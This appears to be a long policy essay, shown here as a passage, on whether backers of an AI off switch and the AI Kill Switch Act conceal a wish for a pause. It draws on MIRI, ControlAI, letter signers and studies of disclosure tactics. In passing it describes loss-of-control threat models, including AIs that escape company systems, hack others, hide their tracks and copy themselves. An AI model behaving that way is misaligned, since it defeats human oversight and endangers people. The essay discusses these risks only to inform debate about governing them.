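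People who want far stronger measures were not reassured, and they did not seem to see Amodei as a secret ally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argued that what Anthropic treats as the top standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate", and that by racing to set that standard the company also speeds up the race to superintelligence. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had said the July letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but a far cry from real candour. He too accused the signers of saying less than they should, but he thought they had left out how bad the danger is.

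### The firms that did not object

None of the objections to the House bills above comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, although both sell the kind of product that an order would switch off. By contrast, some large developers, including Meta, openly criticised SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the pacing letter, which Lieu linked to his kill-switch bill, but that endorsement does not make them supporters of his bill.

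Observers have offered two explanations for big labs' support of safety measures, and people have extended both to the quiet over the bills. The critical one is that the labs want a regulatory moat. The Next Web summarises this as incumbents lobbying to keep competitors out, and calls it "a charge, not a proven motive". O'Callahan's explanation is more charitable: insiders have seen something that worries them and would accept rules that bind everyone.

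The kill-switch duty requires little of a company that runs its models on its own servers, so such a company has no strong reason to fight it, whether it is motivated by greed, fear or neither. That may be enough to explain its attitude to the duty. We would learn more from its attitude to the FRONTIER Act, because outside assessors and an order that could stop a training run would cost a leading developer a lot of money. We would also learn more from its attitude to a bill that bound only the leading developers.

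While Zuckerberg complained about doom, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in September that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling" as Meta got closer to the frontier. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* presented his post alongside Sacks's. A company that cannot advance its models until they are reliable will slow down for its own reasons, much as Sacks had predicted Meta's competitors would.

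### How common is the stealth charge?

Schachtel is the only critic here who accused a bill's backers of hiding their aim. Accusations of regulatory capture were much more common, coming from Sacks, Townhall, critics of the July letter who saw a competitive moat, and, in an international form, Beijing. Thierer and The AI Daily Brief came close to a slippery-slope argument when they wrote about a global gatekeeper and about power that governments don't return. Nobody argued directly that the 2026 bills would stop work at once, though Paul's worry about their breadth leans that way. The other objections were about abuse, free speech, China, vague drafting and gloomy talk.

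The count includes only prominent people whom journalists quoted, and some of their arguments survive only in summaries of posts on X, so it is not a survey of accelerationist opinion. The charge that the proposals are a disguised pause may well be more common in replies and private chats. But critics who argued in public under their own names usually suspected the opposite. Sinofsky and Sacks doubted that the companies meant to slow down at all.

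## Do the advocates hide what they eventually want?

Jordan Schachtel inferred the aim of the AI Kill Switch Act's backers from their funders. A more direct check is to read what advocates of halt preparedness have published, since many have stated what they want. The disguise version of the charge requires that they want a halt and conceal it. Advocates aren't hiding an aim they have published under their own names, but their publications are weaker evidence of what they want, because someone who has never mentioned a halt may still hope for one.

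### MIRI and the off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) openly wants a halt and asks first for the means to carry one out. Barnett and Scher wrote its 2025 agenda on behalf of the institute's Technical Governance Team, not the institute as a whole. They assume that companies will soon build AI that far surpasses human experts, and that nobody knows how to control the goals such systems acquire. They think that by default humans will lose control of these systems and probably go extinct, and that the research needed to prevent this could take decades.

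Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might respond. Governments could keep leaving AI mostly to private companies. The United States could run a national project that races to build superintelligence and uses it to control everyone else's AI. Rival powers could hold one another back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Or countries could build an off switch together and at some point use it. For each future, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of loss of control, misuse, war, and a tyranny or bad values becoming permanent. They rate the off switch "low" on the first three and "mid" on the last, and every other future gets at least one "high".

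These grades are the researchers' own judgements, and they cover only risks. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI separately, as a drawback of the off switch. A reader who expects AI to cure many diseases soon could accept every grade and still prefer one of the other futures.

The advocates ask for an off switch instead of an immediate halt because they think too few people agree on a halt today. Their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". The infrastructure would take time to build, and a halt gets harder as more groups acquire capable models. They add that the monitoring it involves would also help against terrorism and other threats, so people who don't share their fear of extinction should want it too. They conclude that it "should be uncontroversial" for humanity to be able to stop AI development if it decides to.

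Put that way, it's hard to disagree, but most of the controversy is about who would decide. Barnett and Scher suggest the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, any of which could stop dangerous AI work worldwide for decades. Adam Thierer's complaint about a global gatekeeper applies to such an authority, and Barnett and Scher concede some risk that someone would abuse it "for authoritarian ends". So they are wrong to call the capacity uncontroversial. But they didn't use the word to hide their goal, since they explain in the next paragraph that they want the off switch because they favour an eventual halt.

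MIRI's staff were blunter in their April 2026 *Summary* of the agenda. They call a global halt the only sufficient response to the current situation, and add that if a halt is not politically feasible yet, "we should start with an 'off switch'". This is almost exactly what critics suspect, that people ask for preparation because they can't get a pause, except that MIRI says so openly.

A suspicious reader could find better evidence in the 2025 agenda's list of research questions. Barnett and Scher ask which "terms to use or avoid" when talking to decision-makers, and how researchers could stage safe demonstrations that work as convincing warnings. That is message management, and it would look bad in a leaked memo. But they published it, next to a remark that some of the decision-makers' objections will be legitimate and may require changing the plan.

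#### A draft treaty and a committee hearing

MIRI's team has also published in detail what it eventually wants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, and some research on algorithms would be illegal.

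The ban that Scher and colleagues propose is much stricter than anything before Congress. Its threshold is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, which openly imposes a pause, and a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and forgo useful capabilities. They hope it can serve as "an end goal for AI governance", and one of their appendices sets out stages for getting there. People who argue that small steps lead to a halt can cite that appendix, but it is public.

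Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was asked about this before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he admitted that "branding is hard" and said that "building an off-switch doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development". He described the off-switch as the technical, institutional and legal ability to impose "fairly strenuous restrictions" if the political will existed, which he said it did not.

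The word "all" matters in that answer, because MIRI's plan would let companies keep running today's models and building narrow AI for biology and medicine, but would stop the kind of development that OpenAI and Anthropic mainly do. A member who heard only that part might have thought MIRI wanted less than it does. But Bourgon went on to tell the committee that his colleagues had recently drafted a model agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence until people could create it safely.

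### The five groups behind the Kill Switch Act

The press release from Ted Lieu's office quotes five endorsers, who describe the bill in different ways. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and called the bill the braking system that would let American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy, who runs the US branch of ControlAI, called it "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI.

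#### ControlAI

Leahy's eventual aim is public. ControlAI's page about its US work says it "advocates for a global prohibition on the development of superintelligent AI". It reports having briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the need for one, and having helped citizens send over 195,000 messages asking for legislation. A month before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), called a prohibition "the only solution" in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He wanted the United States to ban superintelligence at home first, then work with other countries on an agreement backed by export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing.

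ControlAI has been just as open in Britain. It advised on the amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and it describes that work on the same page as its call for a prohibition.

The organisation also says it does not support policies that fail to address the extinction risk from superintelligence, and gives moratoriums on data centres as an example. Since it supports the AI Kill Switch Act, it presumably thinks the bill addresses that risk, or at least starts to. A critic can reasonably infer that ControlAI values the bill partly for what might come after it. This supports the slope version of the charge, but it is weak evidence for the disguise version, because the press release that announced the bill included Leahy's description of it as a step.

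The best evidence that advocates hide their aims is a phone script on 5 Calls, a website that gives people a text to read when they ring their representatives. ControlAI contributed the material for the page, *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. The page describes the Hugging Face attack, the bill and the employees' letter, but doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or a prohibition. The script asks only that companies have the tools "to regain control of their technology in an emergency". A caller could read it out without learning that ControlAI wants to ban the technology the leading companies are trying to build.

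The script's omission of a worldwide ban leaves some callers less informed than they should be, but they could find out in a minute. The page credits ControlAI by name, and ControlAI says in the first sentences of its home page that it wants to prohibit superintelligent AI. People who campaign for a bill also usually talk about the bill, and H.R. 9917 doesn't contain a worldwide ban. The omission would be more serious if ControlAI had told callers that it wanted nothing beyond the bill.

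The page has a different fault. It lists mandatory testing before deployment among the bill's requirements. The sponsors' own summary lists the duty to keep a shutdown ability, the graduated powers and the incident reports, but no such testing. If anything, this makes the bill sound stronger than the sponsors' summary does, so it seems unlikely to be an attempt to make the bill look harmless.

#### The Future of Life Institute

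The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter, so its support for a pause was already public. In March 2025 its chief government affairs officer asked the Trump administration for both a moratorium and off switches, listing the moratorium first (Van Beek, 2025, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*). The moratorium would cover future systems that might escape human control, including those that can improve or copy themselves.

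Van Beek's "off-switch" is much more limited than MIRI's. It would be built into each advanced system and stop it automatically when it behaves dangerously, and only a person could turn the system back on. He also wanted the chips that run the most sensitive models to stop working unless their licence was regularly renewed. In Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel complained that the effective altruists behind Humans First, whom he links to the institute, "operate in the shadows". But the institute stated its own wish for a moratorium in item 1.1 of a public submission to the White House.

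In autumn 2025 the institute also promoted a statement which, as Scher and colleagues report, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Future of Life Institute staff contrasted the ban with "slowing down AI development" and said that the signatories wanted controllable tools for health, energy and education.

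Whether that contrast is fair depends on how close superintelligence is. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* points out that the statement's loudest opponents believe nobody will build superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. But ControlAI warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and MIRI's draft treaty, which is meant to prevent it, limits training to less computation than companies have already used for released models. If ControlAI is right and the ban set a similar limit, it would soon be a pause for the frontier companies. It is therefore fair to criticize the institute's wording for playing down how much its proposal would probably affect those companies, but the proposal is still a public demand for a prohibition.

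Its endorsement of the AI Kill Switch Act was less revealing. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads its work on AI and national security, talked about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and "American leadership in AI", but did not mention a moratorium or a prohibition. The press release's list of supporters gives Chaudhry's job title in place of the institute's name, apparently by mistake, since the quotation carries the institute's initials.

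#### The other three

The other three endorsements contain no hint of a pause or a ban. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted people to keep "a foot ready at the brake", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted humans to remain "the ones who can say stop". Beall's remark about accelerating points away from a pause. A few sentences in a press release are not a full statement of policy, so the groups' silence about a pause doesn't show that they oppose one, or that they are hiding something, as the accusation requires.

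When the employees' letter came out, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said, "I don't think anyone wants to stop AI now," in remarks collected by thezvi. Taken literally, that is false, because MIRI wants to. It's more plausible about the people who build AI, whom he was discussing.

### The sponsors

Nathaniel Moran has said that AI should keep advancing. Lieu made a more specific case for the bill in an opinion article, *AI already too powerful*. His main example of what was wrong was the June shutdown of Anthropic's two models. The government had used a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies, and it had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". His bill would create milder options.

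Lieu expressed regret that two of the most advanced models in the world had gone offline, which someone who secretly wanted to halt frontier AI would have little reason to do. He could have been pretending, but he also put the milder options into the bill and left out any mention of training, so the bill is poorly suited to a hidden plan for a moratorium.

Legislators who want a pause have also had no need to hide it. Sanders renewed his demand for one when he announced his bill on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar repeat the demand in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. This is better evidence about Lieu, a Democrat, than about Moran, a Republican. Moran would risk more politically by asking for a pause, because his own president opposes one, so he would have more reason to keep quiet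 if he wanted it, though there is no sign that he does.

### People who signed for the option

The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier are the most varied group, and most of them have said nothing about their aims. A copy of the list posted on GitHub on the day of publication has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Only 70 signers, about 6%, left a public comment, and they may well hold stronger views than the rest, in either direction.

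Several commenters stressed that they wanted an option. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, said he did not know whether or when slowing AI down might be necessary, but that failing to plan how to do it "would be negligent". Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought a change of pace might be needed and would take preparation, so having the option was "obviously good". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI acknowledged that "maybe we never need to use it", and Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping."

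Ball's record makes it especially unlikely that he secretly wants a pause. When the Future of Life Institute promoted its prohibition statement in 2025, he publicly criticised it. According to Marketing AI Institute, his main objection was that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without first building it. A ban with an exception for safe systems would therefore need some approved body to build them, and Ball did not want governments, which already have armies and police, to control superintelligence. Nine months later he signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI down. The two positions are consistent, since a person can want the ability to slow AI and still object to a ban that leaves only governments building superintelligence. But if he had privately wanted a moratorium, he would have had no reason to attack people who were openly asking for something close to one.

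Other signers went further. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that people might soon urgently want a coordinated international slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development", and asked why anyone would not at least try to have that option. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, said he used to wish that big gains in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder. At least one signer, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, later backed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop frontier training.

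All three signed their names to these views. A critic can quote Carroll to show that some signers have a ban in mind, but he made the remark in a comment supporting the letter, where anyone judging the letter could read it. He also wrote that people "may" want a ban, which is weaker than wanting one now.

The companies' own statements are closer to Ball's position than to Carroll's. OpenAI endorsed the letter on the grounds that the world may at some point need to slow AI advancement. Sam Altman had said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society would have time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that sells frontier models has obvious reasons not to want an indefinite ban, whatever some of its staff think.

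Mowshowitz, who admires the letter, believes its drafters left the dangers vague on purpose so that more people could sign. If he is right, they concealed how afraid some of the signers are, but not necessarily a plan to halt AI. Mowshowitz himself is very worried about extinction, yet before the Hugging Face attack he opposed forcing a general slowdown because he thought the tools for it were poor and it was too early. He already supported preparing for one, and he wanted any lab that failed safety tests to pause its own training until it could pass them.

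### Can a mixed coalition have one hidden aim?

The advocates don't share an aim, so they cannot all be hiding the same one. Leahy wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, and Beall wants American AI to accelerate. Ball attacked the prohibition statement, and MIRI thinks only a global halt is enough. They agree on some of the means but disagree about whether and how to use them.

A critic could reply that a few members can steer a coalition toward an aim that most don't share, which is the strongest version of the disguise charge against the coalition. In Britain there is evidence of some steering, because ControlAI advised on the shutdown amendment, but ControlAI disclosed that itself. For the American bill, the public record contains an endorsement and a phone script. Neither shows that ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute chose the bill's wording, and a group that wanted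 a prohibition would probably not have chosen wording that doesn't restrict training.

The charge therefore doesn't fit the coalition. It doesn't fit the best-known individuals either, because those who want a halt have said so repeatedly. The script on 5 Calls comes closest to fitting it, because it leaves out the organisation's aim, but the organisation announces that aim almost everywhere else. Nobody can rule out that one of the 267 anonymous signers, or a quiet official at one of the other groups, secretly wants a moratorium. But that would not make the bill a disguised pause unless that person had some influence over what it requires.

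Critics can still make a narrower complaint. Moderate allies make a bill look moderate, and a legislator who talked only to Beall would not learn what Leahy hopes will follow. Someone who votes for the AI Kill Switch Act to get a limited emergency power may be helping people who want much more. However, Leahy's quotation is in the same press release as Beall's.

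## Does openness about eventual aims help or hurt the case for preparedness?

MIRI and ControlAI have published their aims, so the charge of disguise doesn't fit them, but publishing may still have been a tactical mistake. A legislator who would vote for a limited emergency power may hesitate on learning that some of its backers hope for a worldwide halt, and opponents can quote those backers in debate. Keeping quiet carries a different risk, because people who later discover an unstated aim will wonder what else they haven't been told.

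Only people who want a halt have to decide whether to disclose that aim. In a post that thezvi quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball wrote that the slowdown he and most signers he knows have in mind is temporary and would leave AI improving much faster than it does today, so he has no further aim to disclose. The difficulty comes when people like Ball and people who want a ban have to sign the same text.

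### What the July letter could have said

Nate Soares went through the letter Pacing the Frontier clause by clause, and Zvi Mowshowitz answered him on his blog, thezvi. Both think superintelligence could kill everyone and are glad the letter exists, but they disagree about how much of that fear it should have expressed.

The letter begins by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares thought this absurdly mild, since experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about the chance of a bridge collapsing, he wrote, the bridge would close immediately, and a joint statement from them about better commutes would reflect badly on them. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the softest sentence in the letter. Soares also disliked "To realize AI's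 potential", because AI has the potential to wipe people out too, but Mowshowitz thought this objection was too harsh.

Their disagreement over the phrase "address emerging risks" matters more because it concerns whether the letter misleads people. Soares suspected that ordinary readers would think of models that break out of a company's systems and hack other companies. He thought many signers meant AIs that hide their tracks, copy themselves and eventually crowd humanity off the planet. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was the right decision. People can support the same preparations for either reason, so the letter didn't need to specify one.

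That defence justifies the request better than it justifies the description of the danger. A senator who believes that a thousand AI employees are worried about hacking will probably fund better cybersecurity and think the problem is under control. The senator would then have a false belief about the signers, even though every word of the letter is true. Soares made a similar complaint about the phrases "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight", which he thought would make the problem look manageable by ordinary means. Mowshowitz saw these measures as necessary, noted that nobody had called them sufficient, and expected advocates to argue later about whether they were enough.

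Soares thought the letter should have said that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz strongly agreed, and thought people should be able to say this when it is already hedged with "may". But he believed many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop", so he supported the milder wording, though it made him sad.

He gave no estimate of the loss, and nobody can measure it now. Some signers, such as Vie McCoy, who opposes stopping, would probably have refused. Others might have signed, since Soares's sentence also asks only for an option. The researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that about 4% of the employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the mild version. Mowshowitz noted that the share was much higher among the biggest names. If the letter's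 influence came mainly from those names, losing a few chief scientists would have weakened the letter more than losing a hundred engineers.

Soares called "pace" a weasel word, while Mowshowitz thought it one of the letter's best choices. The softer word did not prevent people from reading the letter as a step towards a pause. Steven Sinofsky, who opposed it, read it that way, and so did Senator Bernie Sanders, who supports a pause. In August, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to demand that they pause AI development, and told them that their own scientists had called for "a pause button". But the word did let Ball and others say truthfully that they had not signed a call for a pause, which would have been harder if the text had contained "stop".

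Sanders also quoted the companies' earlier promises against them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would pause scaling whenever its abilities outran its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI made similar commitments in 2025. Anyone who later thinks it is time to stop can use a company's frank statement about when it would do so. Companies may see this as a reason to say less, although the public might think that holding them to the promise is the point of making it.

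Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, signed a broad letter and was still candid about his own views. He called the text close to the best available for that level of consensus, then published what he thought it understated. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, while warning that his numbers change from day to day. If every signer published their views this way, the common text could stay vague without misleading anyone who looked further. However, few signers left a comment on the letter's site, and busy legislators are unlikely to read even those.

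### The argument for saying it

The best-known attack on tactical silence is *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Connor Leahy of ControlAI and a co-writer who signs as Gabe. It describes people who want progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most tasks) to stop but think a stop is infeasible, and who therefore advocate something feasible instead. They fear that voicing an extreme opinion would make others take them less seriously on the feasible proposal, so they are careful about what they say, though they avoid outright lies.

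Leahy and Gabe call this lying anyway. By their definition, a person lies by hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things". They also say it damaged their own work. Many people in AI safety had loudly endorsed responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. When Leahy and Gabe then asked politicians and investors to support a halt, they heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. In their view, each moderate who hides their support for a halt makes it harder for others to ask for one.

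A reader named Daniel objected in the comments, using the minimum wage as an example. Someone who wants $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it can pass, and this is honest unless they deny wanting $20. The objection seems right to me as a defence of asking for halt preparedness, and it describes what most of MIRI's researchers do. But it wouldn't excuse a campaigner who told a legislator that $15 would settle the matter for good. The equivalent in AI would be telling Congress that an off switch is enough while believing that only using it could save anyone.

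Another commenter asked whether most staff at the organisations under attack believed that AI progress should stop. If they didn't, a rule that everyone must confess would cast suspicion of dishonesty on people who simply disagreed. Jordan Schachtel's inference from donors has the same weakness. He and the two essayists all treat the absence of a statement as evidence of a hidden belief, though they hope that belief will lead to opposite outcomes.

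A gap between private and public statements can do harm when people discover it. A commenter on the essay recalled the Senate hearing of May 2023, when Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about an old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, then told the senators that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Pressed again, Altman said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. The commenter thought such mismatches lead people to dismiss talk of extinction as clever marketing. Altman's old remark was already public, so his caution in the hearing gained him very little.

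#### MIRI's policy

MIRI decided to be candid about its aims. Its 2024 communications strategy puts the worldwide shutdown first and calls the off switch "a less dramatic request". The staff gave three reasons. First, other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, which leaves room for a candid one. Second, audiences recognise manipulation and are tired of it. Third, the measures MIRI wants are so drastic that only the full message could motivate anyone to pass them.

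MIRI's last reason supports candour about a halt much better than candour about preparedness. MIRI believes legislators will not shut an industry down until they understand that superintelligence would kill their children. If so, a diluted message will not persuade them to do it. But a legislator can support a registry, or an emergency power like Ted Lieu's, out of concern about cyberattacks alone. MIRI's argument therefore gives no reason to talk about extinction if someone's final goal is the bill itself.

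MIRI also claimed that many people at the pragmatic organisations agree with it in private and say "the watered-down version" in public. Critics of halt preparedness could cite this as testimony for the disguise charge from people who talk to the accused, which is more than Schachtel had. It is still weak evidence, because MIRI named nobody and had an interest in believing that others secretly agreed. The staff of those organisations might also agree that the danger is extreme without agreeing that a worldwide shutdown is the answer.

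MIRI acknowledged that its bluntness might lead people to discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, but it hoped to keep a reputation for straight dealing. The first long comment under the strategy praised MIRI's honesty but called a shutdown premature. The commenter put the risk of human extinction this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%. MIRI's candour did not win the commenter's support, but it led to an argument about whether AI is likely to kill everyone instead of one about MIRI's motives.

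### Experiments on confessing first

Psychologists have studied a related question in mock trials. Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal a damaging fact about their own side before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested this tactic in two studies, reported in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*. In the first, 257 college students read or heard a criminal assault trial in which the damaging evidence about the defendant was absent, the prosecutor introduced it, or the defence lawyer mentioned it first. In the second, 148 students heard a civil negligence case in which the damaging fact concerned a key witness for the plaintiff. In both, early disclosure significantly reduced the harm, apparently because it made the disclosing side more credible.

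Politicians seem to benefit as well. In *Atoning vs. evading when caught transgressing*, by Clementson, Zhao and Beatty, 905 American voters judged politicians' responses to a scandal. Politicians who confessed first or apologised did better than those who stonewalled, changed the subject or said nothing. A second experiment with 277 people found that confessing and apologising did equally well in a sex scandal.

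The explanation that goes with a confession also matters. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments about a politician or doctor who had done something wrong. In the main one, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Taken together, the experiments showed that the wrongdoer seemed more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert, when he explained why he had come forward. MIRI already does something similar when it explains why it asks for an off switch first.

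These results compare the effect of a fact when one side reveals it with its effect when the other side does. They don't show that disclosure works better than keeping a secret that never gets out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for a bill would drop by 4 points if its backers disclosed their wish for a halt, and by 10 points if opponents revealed it. On tactical grounds alone, disclosure is the better choice only if opponents have more than a 40% chance of finding out. That chance is practically 100% for MIRI and ControlAI, whose aims are already public. It is close to zero for one of the 267 anonymous signers of the July letter, so only a moral reason could persuade such a person to speak.

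The tactic can also fail when the audience recognises it. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that it stopped working once opposing counsel told the mock jurors that it had been used on them. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), a study of how organisations announce bad news, early disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. A lobbyist's audience usually does know this. An opponent of the AI Kill Switch Act could easily tell the House that MIRI admits its aim only to look honest, but would then be conceding that MIRI admits it and could no longer call the aim hidden.

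*Softening the blow* (2013) found that companies that already had a poor reputation gained considerably from disclosing bad news themselves, but for well-regarded companies it made no difference who disclosed it. If the same holds for advocacy groups, candour would help most with audiences who already distrust them, such as Schachtel's readers.

The comparison with a trial is limited because a juror judges something that has already happened, while a legislator has to guess what a vote will lead to. A confession makes a defendant easier to believe about the rest of the case. An advocate who says, "I want this registry, and later I want a halt," becomes more believable about both statements, including the one that worries the legislator. Disclosure should therefore weaken the charge of disguise, but it may well strengthen the slippery-slope charge. The courtroom research does not show which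 effect would be larger.

### Do openly radical allies hurt the moderates?

Even if candour suits MIRI, it may embarrass coalition partners that want only preparedness. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they have long disagreed about whether it makes moderates look reasonable or makes the whole movement look extreme.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested radical aims separately from radical methods. In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating and using animals. The group pursued its aim either through peaceful demonstrations or by blocking traffic and dousing streets with animal blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.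 The other experiment had 1,656 participants and used climate groups, where the radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within a year.

When the first group used radical methods, support for the moderate group rose slightly, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal study and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale in the climate study. Each gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims made no significant difference to support for the moderate group in either study, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal study, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals.

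MIRI and ControlAI openly want a worldwide ban, while other groups ask for an emergency power. Their aim may be radical, but their methods are much less so, since they publish papers and brief legislators. On these results, being candid would lose them support, but would neither help nor hurt Americans for Responsible Innovation or the AI Policy Network. That is mildly good news for openness, because it suggests that the moderates' fear of being tainted by association is exaggerated.

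The experiment differs from the politics of AI in ways that may matter. Its two groups were separate, whereas ControlAI and the AI Policy Network endorsed the same bill in the same press release. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the factions are really one group. Critics who point to shared donors are trying to make that case. The experiment's participants also read about both groups in quick succession, which probably made the contrast stronger.

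Later studies suggest that moderates gain most when they distance themselves from radicals. In *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical climate group raised support for a moderate one only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. Ball did something similar when he distinguished the July letter from the 2023 pause campaign. A moderate who sincerely opposes a halt loses nothing by doing this, but one who privately wants a halt would have to disown people he agrees with to gain support, which is the behaviour Leahy and Gabe condemned.

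Field evidence is more mixed. University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* describes a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who found effects in both directions and thought radicals were more likely to harm moderates when they used violence. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* covers 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. Short bursts of coverage of the more radical Last Generation were associated with more support for the moderate Fridays for Future in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but with less support in comments at right-leaning ones. Neither pattern lasted. In the American experiments, by contrast, party made no difference. If the German pattern did apply to AI, MIRI's candour would be more likely to reduce support for Nathaniel Moran than for Lieu.

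No published study seems to have compared how people respond to the case for an off switch when its backers say they want an eventual halt, when an opponent reveals this, and when nobody mentions it. Both sides in the dispute over candour are therefore extrapolating from evidence on assault trials, political scandals and animal rights.

### Handguns, intelligent design and civil unions

Political history includes cases closer to a campaign for legislation, though they lack control groups. In July 1976 The New Yorker published an interview with Nelson "Pete" Shields, a DuPont executive who had joined the campaign for gun control after his son was murdered. Shields said that, given political realities, the first federal law would have to be very modest, and that his organisation would be satisfied "not with half a loaf but with a slice". The campaign would first slow the production and sale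 of handguns, then get them registered, and finally make possession illegal for nearly everyone outside the police, the military and a few licensed groups. He expected this to take seven to ten years.

Opponents of gun control have quoted the interview ever since, often in reply to proposals that would ban nothing. They kept quoting it after Shields's organisation became Handgun Control, Inc., and said it did not seek a general ban. This is the best example of the harm candour can do, because Shields gave his opponents the aim, the order of the steps and an admission that the first step was small for tactical reasons. MIRI's staff have given their opponents much the same material by presenting the off switch as a first step.

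Silence might not have saved Shields's campaign. In November 1976 voters in Massachusetts, a relatively liberal state, rejected a ban on private handguns by more than two to one. Gun owners had reason to suspect that some campaigners wanted a ban even if Shields never said so, and his words hurt because the aim was unpopular. Advocates of a pause in AI development may be in a better position, since half of American adults supported one in the poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite. Few voters own anything that a halt would take away, but companies and an administration hostile to regulation would still exploit the quotation.

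The Discovery Institute in Seattle took the opposite approach with intelligent design, the claim that some features of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause. In public, supporters presented it as a scientific theory. An internal 1998 plan, known as the Wedge Document, set out a strategy to defeat "scientific materialism" and replace it with an understanding of nature as God's creation. The plan appeared online in 1999. The institute later described it as a fundraising proposal and said its goals were not secret.

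Six years after the leak, parents in Dover, Pennsylvania, went to court to stop a school board from having teachers refer pupils to intelligent design. The philosopher Barbara Forrest testified about the Wedge Document as an expert witness for the parents, and Judge John Jones cited it when he ruled in December 2005 that the policy was unconstitutional. The institute had not written the policy and had opposed making intelligent design compulsory, but its memo helped to defeat the policy. Jones was harsher about the local board members, some of whom, he wrote, would "time and again lie to cover their tracks".

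Part of the damage came from constitutional law. American courts could strike down a school policy because its purpose was religious, so the document would have been relevant even if the institute had published it openly. Wanting a moratorium is legal, and a judge would be unlikely to strike down a chip registry because one of its supporters wanted one. The effect on trust does apply to halt preparedness. Critics could present the document as proof that the institute's public arguments were a front, and the institute's later claims of openness came too late to prevent this. An unpublished strategy memo about halt preparedness would probably have the same effect, which MIRI has avoided by publishing its own.

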